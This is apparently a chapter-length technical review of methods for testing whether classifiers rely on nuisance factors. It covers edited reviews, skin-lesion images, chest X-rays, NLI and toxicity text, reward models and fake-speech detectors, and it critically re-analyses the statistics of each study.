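However, these edits change the label, because diners who liked the food give more stars. A change in the predicted rating is therefore partly or wholly correct. Readers rated both versions, so an investigator can compare the change in the model's prediction with the change in the readers' ratings.

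| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Change in readers' rating (stars) | Change in BERT's prediction (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model, further to predict the ratings, and they consider its numbers well aligned with the readers'. That is fair for food and noise, but BERT responds to service about 0.44 stars more strongly than the readers do. This excess is approximate because the readers' averages cover the whole collection, and the model's may not cover the same reviews. A label-preserving edit leaves the true label unchanged, so the whole change in the model's output counts as excess.

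Abraham and colleagues also estimated each edit's effect without using the edited review. They replaced it with a different, unedited review that had the same predicted aspect ratings, and measured how much the model's output differed between that review and the original. This simple method did better than almost all of the more elaborate explanation methods they tested.

### Surgical ink on 130 skin lesions

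Surgeons often mark a suspicious lesion with gentian violet, a purple ink, before they remove it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), by Julia Winkler and colleagues, measured how such marks affect a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, marked the skin, and photographed the same lesions again. They then made a third set by cropping the marks out of the images.

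| Images | Melanomas detected | Benign moles classified correctly | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 of 23 (95.7%) | 90 of 107 (84.1%) | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 of 23 (100%) | 49 of 107 (45.8%) | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 (100%) | 104 of 107 (97.2%) | 0.993 |

Ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. The AUC fell only slightly, because most melanomas still scored higher than most benign moles, but the scores shifted relative to the threshold. Reporting only the AUC would have obscured most of the problem, and reporting only the share of melanomas detected would have made ink look helpful.

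The unmarked photographs are a better baseline than the cropped images for measuring the effect of ink. If cropping had only removed the ink, the network should have done about as well on the cropped images as on the unmarked photographs. But it raised only 3 false alarms on the cropped images, compared with 17 on the unmarked photographs. Cropping must therefore have changed something else that affects the score, perhaps by removing surrounding skin or making the lesion fill more of the image, so the difference between the marked and cropped images overstates the effect of ink.

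The experiment shows that the network relies on the ink. Whether this is a shortcut depends on the training data, which contained more than 120,000 images. The researchers suggest that melanomas in these images were marked more often than benign moles, but they did not retrain the network to test this.

The group then tested scale bars, the small rulers that cameras print on skin images. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, digitally pasted bars from six manufacturers onto images of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. Without a bar, a market-approved network classified 87.9% of the benign moles correctly. Four of the bars reduced this to between 0% and 43.9%, while the other two had no significant effect. Testing only one bar could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about scale bars in general.

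The lowest AUC with a bar was 0.520, barely better than chance, so the network had almost lost the ability to rank melanomas above moles. Moving the threshold could not have fixed this, though it might have repaired much of the harm from ink.

*Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* kept images with ink markings, arguing that ink was probably less of a problem because the dataset had no benign lesions and every lesion needed surgery. Ink therefore can't correlate with malignancy within the dataset, but it could still correlate with invasiveness, which was the label. The paper acknowledges that doctors might be more likely to outline thick melanomas.

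### Generated edits to chest X-rays

Doctors can't remove a patient's pacemaker just to take another X-ray. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) instead remove it from the image with a diffusion model, a program that produces images by gradually removing noise.

The program adds noise to the original X-ray and then removes it step by step. A separate classifier that recognises pacemakers guides each step towards an image with or without one, and a penalty keeps the result close to the original. From halfway through, the program restores any region that has barely changed, which confines the edit to a small area. Editing 1,000 photographs of faces took 46 minutes, compared with more than 12 hours for an earlier method.

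To test whether the edits reveal reliance on a suspected shortcut, Weng and colleagues needed classifiers that relied on it to different degrees. For each task, they built three training sets, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the images with the disease also showed the shortcut. The 50% set was balanced, so the shortcut did not help to predict the disease. One task was to detect an enlarged heart, with pacemakers as the shortcut. Another was to detect a collapsed lung, with chest drains (tubes inserted to treat it) as the shortcut.

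In the table below, the first AUC comes from test images with the same bias as the training set and the second from balanced test images. The last three columns give the change in the disease score after an edit.

| Shortcut and bias | AUC, same bias | AUC, balanced | Removing it | Adding it | Mean size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | −0.40 | +0.26 | 0.36 |
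| Pacemaker, 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 0.15 |
| Pacemaker, 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.12 |
| Chest drain, 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | −0.04 | +0.22 | 0.13 |
| Chest drain, 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | −0.01 | +0.10 | 0.07 |
| Chest drain, 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.03 |

The edits had larger effects on the classifiers with more biased training data, as they should. If pacemakers and printed text tend to appear on the same X-rays, erasing only the pacemaker can also show which of them the classifier relies on, while the fall in AUC on a balanced test can't.

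The mean size of the change ignores its direction, and it needs a baseline. It was 0.12 for the classifier trained on balanced pacemaker data, although removing and adding pacemakers hardly changed the average score. The edits evidently moved individual scores up and down for reasons that had little to do with pacemakers. The signed average detects reliance on pacemakers much more clearly here. With 75% bias, the average effect of removal was −0.14, compared with +0.01 for the balanced classifier. The mean size was 0.15, which is hard to tell from 0.12.

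Removing and adding the factor also had opposite effects on the average score for the most biased classifiers, but moved it in the same direction for the balanced ones. The same was true in two further tasks, which used rulers in photographs of skin lesions and smiles in portraits. With smiles, both edits lowered the average age score, by 0.09 and 0.04. Reliance on smiling would not normally produce this pattern, so the generator was probably changing something else.

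Adding a nuisance feature can affect a classifier's score more than removing it. Adding a chest drain to an X-ray raised the most biased classifier's score by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04, so an investigator who only removed drains would have found little effect. The generator may have left traces of the thin tubes when removing them, or patients with drains may have other signs of treatment that the classifier also recognises.

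Weng and colleagues warn that a generator can learn the same correlation as the classifier. If most pacemaker patients in its training data have enlarged hearts, the generator may shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker, which changes the label along with the nuisance factor. To reduce this risk, they trained the pacemaker classifier that guides the edits only on patients with the disease.

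### Image editors that search for a change

A counterfactual explanation reverses the procedure. The investigator uses a generator to find the smallest realistic change that would flip the prediction, then examines what changed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) illustrates this with a smile classifier. In one portrait, the generator altered the mouth so that the person smiled. In another, it left the mouth alone and made a watermark more opaque, which suggests that the classifier had learned to rely on the watermark.

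This can uncover a factor that nobody suspected, but somebody has to inspect the images, and a few striking examples do not show how much the factor matters on average. It is therefore a good way to find candidate factors for the paired design, in which the investigator chooses the factor and measures the change in score.

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, bring the two approaches closer together. Their generator contains its own classifier and lets a user switch named concepts on or off while the rest of the image stays largely the same. It also preserves correlations between features, which should make the images more plausible. This could be a disadvantage for diagnosing shortcuts, because if the generator links enlarged hearts with pacemakers, switching on the pacemaker could enlarge the heart too.

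An audit can reach the wrong conclusion even when its images look plausible. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) therefore uses classifiers trained to detect one known concept, so that the correct result is known beforehand. It also includes a classifier trained on shuffled labels, for which an audit should find nothing. It applies the same test to TCAV and a method based on observational data.

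### From proposed text patterns to verified edits

The methods above start with a factor that somebody already suspects or notices in an image. *UNMASK*, Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava's method for text classifiers, uses language models to propose the factors as well as to edit them. Its main test is natural language inference, in which a classifier predicts whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, both trained on MNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs.

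1. **Propose patterns.** GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, such as whether the hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "never". From 5,000 examples, it produced 625 patterns.
2. **Check the code.** Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each line does what its description promises, and GPT-4o rewrites those that do not. Removing faulty and duplicate patterns left 172.
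3. **Filter by correlation.** For each pattern and label, the program calculates an odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The association has to be statistically significant, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5, in one part of the data and again in another. The program drops patterns that are nearly universal within a class or predict it poorly, and keeps the ten best of the rest.
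4. **Screen on counter-examples.** The program checks whether the model over-predicts a pattern's usual label on examples where that label is wrong. All ten patterns passed for both models.
5. **Edit the text.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the relationship between the sentences. The code from the first step confirms that the pattern has gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the new pair without seeing the original label, and the program accepts the edit only if the two labels match. Otherwise, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
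6. **Test the pairs.** The program subtracts the model's original probability for the pattern's usual label from its probability after the edit. It concludes that the model relies on the pattern if the average falls by more than 3 percentage points and a paired test finds the fall significant at the 1% level.

One run of the procedure cost less than $10. In the results below, a pair is an original example with its edited version.

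| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | Mean change (points) | Pairs | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Yes | Yes |
| Over half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | 188 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | 141 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Yes | Yes |
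| "Never", "none" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | 152 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Yes | Yes |
| "Is", "was" or similar in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | Yes | No |
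| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | No | No |

The researchers edited the text and found that BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Correlations in the training data cannot explain this difference because both models had the same training data, and the screening on counter-examples cannot explain it because all ten patterns passed. For RoBERTa, the other four patterns had looked suspicious in existing data, but the edits did not show that the model relied on them.

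The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test for both models, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as evidence that a strong correlation does not guarantee reliance. They are right in general, but this pattern is a poor example. It is rare, so the test had only 27 pairs, and the mean change of −7.4 points is larger than two of the changes that counted as reliance. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, but argue that the effect is small enough to suggest real independence.

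Their test statistics for BERT do not support that argument. Dividing the mean change by the standard deviation of the changes gives 0.32 for this pattern and 0.28 for ordinary negation, which passed because it had 421 pairs. It is therefore still unclear whether BERT relies on the rare pattern. RoBERTa's result for "is" in the premise and "no" in the hypothesis is a better example of a correlation that the model does not rely on, since 78 pairs showed almost no effect.

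### Whether the edits preserved the label

Qwen3-32B agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80.3% of 1,350 sentence pairs from a collection chosen because people often disagree about them. As a more direct check, a graduate-level reviewer examined 100 accepted edits. The edits preserved the label in 45 of 50 inference pairs and 49 of 50 online comments from a second task, or 94 of 100 in total, and removed the pattern in 98 of 100.

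All five faulty edits to the inference pairs were borderline cases, such as replacing "never" with "rarely". But this kind of change moves a contradiction closer to neutral, so a sound model should lower its probability of contradiction. The analysis has to correct for faulty edits because that drop can look like reliance on the nuisance.

A published example shows an error in the opposite direction. The premise states that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda, and the hypothesis denies this because "no one" knows the style. The edited hypothesis says that the temples "cannot" take this form because the style is "unknown". It still contradicts the premise and still contains a negation, but the program counts the negation as removed because its word list includes "can't" and not "cannot". If BERT responds to negation in general, and not just to the listed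 words, edits like this will understate its reliance on negation.

### Patterns removed together

The same edit to the temple example removed four patterns at once. By default, *UNMASK* prompts GPT-4o to remove all the targeted patterns in a text together, then attributes the change in probability to every pattern that disappeared. The nine patterns that BERT relied on are therefore not nine separate findings. Three of them measure the overlap between the sentences in slightly different ways, and five involve words such as "no" and "never".

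The problem is more serious in the second task, detecting toxic comments. Removing names of ethnic or religious groups lowered one BERT model's predicted probability of toxicity by 52.1 points, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 66.8 points. A comment can contain both a group name and an insult. Suppose one model gives a score of 0.9 to any comment with an insult and 0.2 to all others, while a second model gives 0.9 to any comment with an insult or a group name.

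| Version of the comment | Model that responds to insults | Model that responds to either |
|---|---|---|
| Insult and group name | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Insult only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Group name only | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Removing both the group name and the insult from the original comment lowers either model's score by 0.7. Attributing this drop to the group name would be wrong for the model that responds only to insults. Removing only the group name doesn't distinguish the models either, because both scores stay at 0.9, even though one model would flag a polite comment for mentioning the group. Scoring all four versions of the comment, with and without each pattern, does distinguish them.

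Ravuru and Srivastava ran a stricter test on the comments, removing one pattern at a time and keeping the others. Nine of the ten patterns still passed for BERT. The exception was interjections, whose removal along with other patterns had lowered the probability of toxicity by 24.3 points. They call the effect of joint removal an upper limit on each pattern's own contribution, but this holds only if the other patterns do not push the score in the opposite direction.

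A classifier of toxic comments should respond to insults, so they are not a nuisance factor. The effect of group names is more worrying, because mentioning a group is not toxic.

### Why sentiment words appeared to have no effect

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the procedure to BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The patterns it found were mostly lists of words such as "excellent", "superb" and "terrible". SST-2, a collection of short texts, had enough examples to test five patterns, and IMDB, a collection of longer reviews, had enough to test eight. None of the patterns passed, and the average change in probability was 0.3 points in SST-2 and 0.7 points in IMDB.

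They consider this the correct result, because the task is about sentiment words. They also say the models have learned to ignore these correlations, which does not follow. An edit that removes "excellent" has to keep the review positive, so the new version must express approval in some other way. The instructions to GPT-4o forbid simple synonyms, but it can still rephrase the praise. IMDB reviews average 231 tokens (words or parts of words), so there may also be plenty of praise left elsewhere in the review. A model that relies heavily on sentiment words could therefore give both versions almost the same score.

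Two other results suggest that such models do rely on these patterns. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions associated with them from BERT's representations, its accuracy on IMDB fell from 92% to 72%. In the restaurant reviews of Abraham and colleagues, where the edits could change the label, turning negative comments about the food into positive ones raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars.

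The null result indicates that rewriting a review does not by itself change the score much, so it is still useful as a check on the procedure. It cannot show that BERT ignores sentiment words, because any edit that preserves the label must also preserve the sentiment.

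## Checking that the edit changed only the nuisance

An edit meant to change only the nuisance factor can change the score even if the classifier does not rely on that factor, because the change in score is the combined effect of everything the edit altered. The edit may change other properties of the input, as when a language model that shortens a text also corrects its spelling. It may hide a core feature, as when a filter that removes traffic noise also removes part of the voice. It may also produce an input so unlike the training data that the classifier's response reveals little about ordinary inputs.

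### Rewriting a text twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) addresses off-target changes, which are changes to anything other than the attribute the investigator meant to change. The paper studies reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training so that the chatbot learns to give high-scoring answers. If a reward model favours long answers whatever their content, the chatbot will learn to pad its answers.

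In one example, a reward model gave a score of −7.6 to a film review that began with the word "It" and was full of typing errors. GPT-4o then rewrote the review to begin with a consonant, but also corrected the spelling, although it had been told to change nothing else. The new version scored −5.6. An investigator who compared the two would conclude that beginning with a vowel lowers a review's score by 2.0 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions therefore suggests, more plausibly, that the first letter has no effect.

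To write this as an estimator, let R be the score, and let Re(y, w) be text y rewritten so that the attribute has the value w, which is 1 if the text has the attribute and 0 if it does not. For a text that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

For a text without it, the estimated effect is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Averaging separately over the texts with and without the attribute gives an effect for each group. The overall effect is the average of the two, weighted by the number of texts in each group. The original text is used only to produce the rewrites and is not part of the comparison.

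The method requires two assumptions. The off-target changes must have the same distribution in both directions, so that GPT-4o is as likely to correct spelling when it adds the attribute as when it removes it. The score must also be a sum g(w, z) + h(u), where z stands for the properties that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and u for those it may change, such as spelling. The errors then cancel as follows for a text with the attribute:

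1. The original scores g(1, z) + h(u), and the first rewrite scores g(0, z) + h(u′).
2. Subtracting the rewrite from the original gives the effect, g(1, z) − g(0, z), plus an error of h(u) − h(u′). In the film review, this error was −2.0.
3. The second rewrite scores g(1, z) + h(u″). Subtracting the first rewrite gives the same effect plus h(u″) − h(u′).
4. Since u′ and u″ come from the same distribution, the last two terms are equal on average and cancel.

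Reber and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the estimates are correct on average and become more precise as the number of texts grows. They present the assumptions as sufficient conditions to show that imperfect rewrites can work, and don't claim that real rewrites satisfy them exactly.

They also tested the method in cases where they had good reason to expect a particular answer. In each test, they planted a correlation in the texts they were scoring and gradually strengthened it. The models did not change, so a good estimate should have stayed about the same.

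| Attribute and model | Planted correlation | Expected effect | Comparing group averages | One rewrite | Two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting with a vowel, reward model | Typing errors only in reviews that start with a vowel | About zero | Increasingly negative | Increasingly negative | About zero |
| Length, sentiment classifier | Positive reviews longer | About zero | Changes greatly | Near zero, but increasingly negative | About zero |
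| Helpfulness, reward model | Helpful answers more complex | Positive and constant | Increases | Nearly constant | Nearly constant, slightly steadier |

The vowel test is the most convincing because we know the off-target change and the first letter of a review is very unlikely to matter. The sentiment classifier might have learned a slight dependence on length, so the true value there is only approximately zero.

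### Length bias in reward models

Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than they got by comparing the average scores of long and short answers. They suggest that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages in this way. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was designed to correct several supposed biases in an earlier model, including a preference for length. The new estimates suggest that it improved less than it appeared to, and that it may now penalise complexity.

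Eight randomly chosen answers, printed with the scores for all three versions of each, show the size of the correction. The average length effect is 0.019 when each original is compared with its first rewrite, but 0.002 when the two rewrites are compared. Eight answers are far too few to estimate length bias, but in this sample almost all of the apparent effect came from the rewriting. Several of the originals were informal and badly punctuated, and GPT-4o tidied them whether it was lengthening or shortening them.

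The errors may not cancel for length either. A language model has to add something to lengthen an answer and leave something out to shorten it. If the additions are useful facts, the difference between the two rewrites includes the value of those facts, which a good reward model ought to recognise. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which used the double rewrite to study five suspected biases, includes an example of this problem. Its longer answer about exercise adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a mention of stress hormones.

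They therefore asked people to judge 100 pairs for each bias, with three judgements per pair. The reward models they tested scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs and the list version higher in 89.5%. The models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, because people liked the lists too, but the disagreement over length was substantial. So some preference for length remains after double rewriting, and people do not fully share it, although we cannot tell from these pairs how much of it is a response to length alone.

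Some texts have no sensible counterpart. When GPT-4o was asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes positive and then negative again, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by reading samples, and used only datasets in which the attribute made sense throughout. A third rewrite would provide a further check because it has the same attribute value as the first. A difference between the average scores of the first and third rewrites would show that the text drifts with each rewrite and that the errors do not cancel.

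### Edits to silence, spectrum and energy in fake speech

Rewriting twice does not help if the edit destroys the evidence that the classifier needs. Rubio and colleagues had to consider this in their study of fake-speech detectors. In their causal graph, the source of a recording leaves intrinsic artefacts, which come from synthesis, and idiosyncratic artefacts, which come from one developer's choices. Telephone lines and codecs also affect the sound, but independently of the source.

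For an idiosyncratic artefact to be a shortcut, they require that it be associated with the class in the training corpus and that the detector rely on it instead of the intrinsic artefacts. Non-speech met the first condition in their comparison of the datasets. To test the second, they made thirteen edits to the test recordings. Four removed part of the spectrum, three added noise at increasing strengths, two changed the peak loudness, and four added non-speech. They applied each edit to the fakes alone and then to both classes.

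All their detectors combined XLS-R, a large pretrained speech model, with a smaller classification network. Of the four considered here, the RB detectors learned from recordings with random distortions, and the DA detectors from recordings with a different set of alterations, which included trimming non-speech. Detectors labeled 19 were trained on ASVspoof 2019 alone, and those labeled 24 on both ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5.

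Performance is measured by a detection cost, a weighted sum of the share of genuine recordings rejected and the share of fakes accepted. Rubio and colleagues report how much each edit raised this cost relative to its value on unedited recordings, the clean cost. A relative increase of δ multiplies the clean cost by 1 + δ. Adding four seconds of digital silence to the start of the fakes gave RB-19 a relative increase of 63.73, one of the largest in the study. But its clean cost was only 0.004, so the cost rose to 0.004 × 64.73, or about 0.26. Allowing for rounding in the clean cost, the true figure lies between 0.23 and 0.29. Despite the large relative increase, RB-19 performed about as well on padded fakes as DA-24 did on unedited recordings, where DA-24's cost was 0.261.

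The same conversion gives the absolute costs for the other detectors on ASVspoof 2019.

| Detector | Clean | Silence added to fakes | Silence added to both classes | 0–2 kHz removed from fakes | 0–2 kHz removed from both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RB-19 | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RB-24 | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| DA-19 | 0.203 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.83 |
| DA-24 | 0.261 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

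To interpret these costs, we need their scale. With the weights Elabid and Arar list for ASVspoof 2019, accepting every fake costs 0.5 and rejecting every genuine recording costs 0.95. One value in the table exceeds their sum, so Rubio and colleagues must have rescaled the cost or used different weights. The usual rescaling divides by the smaller figure, which turns the two costs into 1 and 1.9. If they did this, a cost of 0.26 means RB-19 accepted about a quarter of the padded fakes and caught the rest.

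Rubio and colleagues recognise that a tiny clean cost can inflate a relative increase, and say they report absolute costs for comparing detectors. But some of their conclusions still depend on the relative increases. For example, they say the RB and DA detectors differ by two orders of magnitude in their response to non-speech. The relative increases for RB-19 and DA-19 are 63.73 and 0.49, which differ by a factor of 130, but the absolute increases are about 0.25 and 0.10, which differ by a factor of about 2.5.

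They also report that the effect almost disappears on ASVspoof 2021, where the relative increase for leading white noise falls from 65.95 to 0.67. RB-19's clean cost there is 0.302, so the absolute increase falls only from about 0.26 to 0.20. The benchmark's organisers had reduced the imbalance in non-speech between the classes, which changed the data but not the detector. A detector that relies on silence should still do so on recordings where silence is uninformative.

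### Lost evidence and unfamiliar inputs

Removing everything below 2 kHz from both classes made all four detectors much worse. Rubio and colleagues take this as a sign that the filter hides intrinsic artefacts. Removing a shortcut in the corpus should mainly affect the detectors that learned it, whereas removing genuine evidence should affect them all, and much of the energy of speech is below 2 kHz. The argument is plausible, and an investigator who saw only the large drop for RB-24 could easily have mistaken it for evidence of a spectral shortcut.

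Filtering only the fakes raised the costs of the RB detectors, and filtering the genuine recordings as well raised them further. These detectors made more errors of both kinds, as one would expect if filtering had removed evidence they used. The DA detectors rejected fakes slightly more often after filtering, but they also rejected many filtered genuine recordings, about nine in ten for DA-19 on the rescaled cost. They may have lost evidence too, or they may treat any recording without low frequencies as fake because their training data contained none.

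*Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same ambiguity in images. If a network performs worse after some pixels are masked, those pixels may have been informative, or the masked images may differ too much from the images the network was trained on.

The proposed remedy is to mask random pixels during training too, so that the model is familiar with masking. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) found in experiments on text that models trained on masked inputs handle altered inputs far better. The size of the effect depends on the model. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) retrained two image classifiers with half of each image missing. Retraining greatly changed how a convolutional network responded to missing regions, but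 hardly changed the response of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and can omit some of them.

However, the retrained network is a new model, and a diagnosis of it may not apply to the model in use. When the nuisance is silence, training on recordings with random amounts of padding would make padding familiar, but it would also weaken the link between silence and the label, and might remove the shortcut the investigator was trying to find.

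### Codecs and domain shift

Rubio and colleagues use telephone codecs as a contrast with non-speech. GSM, an old mobile-phone codec, gave relative increases of 0.81 for RB-19 and 0.68 for DA-19, while G.722, a higher-quality codec, had almost no effect on any detector. They interpret similar losses across detectors as domain shift, since poor sound quality makes the task harder for all detectors, whereas detectors trained differently should learn different shortcuts.

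Uniform losses across detectors are a useful pattern to look for, though these losses were not entirely uniform. The highest increase under GSM was 4.06, five times the figure for RB-19. Uniformity is also weak evidence by itself, because detectors trained on the same flawed corpus could all learn the same shortcut and degrade equally when it fails. The graph provides a better argument, because detectors cannot learn a codec shortcut from training data in which codecs were applied without regard to class, or not at all. When Sahidullah and colleagues compressed only one class, mu-law coding became a shortcut for one of their detectors. An investigator should therefore check how codecs are distributed across the classes in the training data before attributing a loss to domain shift.

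### What four seconds of silence can show

Rubio and colleagues draw their firmest conclusion about added silence. This edit changes only non-speech, which contains no traces of synthesis, so they argue that the resulting loss unambiguously reflects a shortcut. That conclusion requires ruling out three other explanations.

One possibility is that the edit removed the speech. The detectors take inputs of 64,600 samples, just over four seconds, and the padding is 64,000 samples long. If the researchers padded each recording before cutting it to length, only 600 samples of the original would remain, or less than 0.04 seconds. Alongside their results, they report the content, position and duration of the padding, but not whether they padded or cut first.

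The costs suggest that the speech survived. If only a few hundredths of a second of each recording had remained, genuine and fake inputs would have been almost identical, and a detector would have had to accept or reject nearly all of both, at a rescaled cost of around 1 or 1.9. Yet padding both classes lowered DA-19's cost from 0.203 to 0.18, and a detector is unlikely to do better with so little audio than with the whole recording. This reasoning assumes that all the detectors received their test inputs in the same way. Padding the end of the fakes raised RB-19's cost to about 0.18. This result gives some independent support, because the beginning of the recording stays in place whether the padding or the cut came first, provided that the cut keeps the beginning.

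Another explanation is that padding changes how the detector represents the speech. Elabid and Arar measured this in WavLM, a different pretrained speech model. One of its early steps rescales the signal using the mean and variance of the whole file, so added zeros also alter the representation of the part with speech. In a random sample of files padded to four seconds, the representation at the fourth layer changed by 31% of its own magnitude on average. For trimmed files with more than three seconds of padding, the figure was about 94%. XLS-R may behave differently and would have to be measured separately. But an edit can change what the classifier computes from the speech even if it leaves the speech samples in the waveform untouched. Rubio and colleagues found that XLS-R's internal representations moved when they added non-speech, which they consider definitive proof of a shortcut, but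 unfamiliar padding could also cause that movement.

The remaining explanation is that the silence shifted all the scores. Rubio and colleagues chose each threshold on unedited recordings, so a uniform rise in scores would let more fakes through even if the classes stayed equally well separated. Padding only the fakes leaves the errors on genuine recordings unchanged, so any difference when both classes are padded must come from the genuine ones. For RB-19, padding both classes gave a slightly smaller relative increase than padding only the fakes (63.07 instead of 63.73). The detector therefore rejected fewer genuine recordings once they were padded, which means that silence pushed both classes towards "genuine".

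DA-24, by contrast, caught more of the fakes after padding, but its cost doubled when the genuine recordings were padded too. Rubio and colleagues describe the DA detectors as fully decoupled from non-speech, which is clearly too strong for DA-24, whose scores fall when silence is added. The equal error rate of each detector after padding would show how much of the lost performance a new threshold could recover.

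A uniform shift still counts as reliance, because the score changes with the silence, but it doesn't show why the detector responds. For RB-19, a shortcut remains the most likely reason, and the evidence for it is good, though not "unambiguous". Genuine recordings in the training data have longer silences, so a detector that learned this should give padded recordings higher scores, and RB-19 does. If the padding were merely unfamiliar to the detector, the scores could have moved in either direction. White noise in place of silence had nearly the same effect, and scores from RB-24, which was also trained without trimming, moved the same way.

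### Sham edits and negative controls

A sham edit puts the input through the whole editing process but leaves the nuisance factor unchanged. Researchers can then subtract the effects of the editing process itself, just as a placebo group in a drug trial lets them subtract the effects of taking a pill. A sham edit is a form of negative control, which *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) defines as a check for an association that should be absent if the study's assumptions hold.

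For image generators, the simplest sham edit is to request a value the image already has, such as adding a pacemaker to an X-ray that already shows one. The image should not change. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) derives this check, called composition, and two others from the axioms of counterfactuals. Reversibility requires that changing a factor and changing it back restores the original image, and effectiveness requires that the factor takes the requested value. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) repeats the edit and its reversal several times, which makes small errors easier to see.

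An editor that changes nothing can pass some of these checks. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that always returning the original image would earn perfect scores for composition and reversibility. A good result on a sham edit therefore means little unless the investigator also confirms that the real edit works.

The sham should resemble the real edit as closely as possible. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, built a system that proposes shortcuts in image classifiers and tests each one by editing images. When the system compared each edit against a minor change to the pixels, it wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, which repeated the operation without changing the suspected factor, such as by replacing one land background with another. When Alavi used such placebos as the baseline instead, the false confirmations fell to zero, and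 the system still confirmed every suspected shortcut it had confirmed in the first round. The false confirmations arose because the system tests images with unusually high or low scores, and almost any large edit moves those scores. For leading silence, an equivalent placebo would replace the existing silence with a different silence of the same length.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, use paraphrases as sham edits for text. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed a language model's answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence changed it 14.1% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrase comparison, a researcher might have reported substantial gender bias.

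The amount of text a paraphrase replaces also affects how many answers change. For a question about whether a patient could manage at home, a smaller model changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase replaced 5% of the text, and 14% when it replaced 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each real edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar amount of text. When they re-examined a published study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice from language models this way, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for a more colourful writing style and the smaller of two models.

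A method this strict might miss real effects, so they included a positive control, a test where an effect should certainly appear. They swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The smaller model's answer changed in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. For a negative control, they made the patient one year older and asked the same question. Four of five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was barely significant, with a p-value just below 5%.

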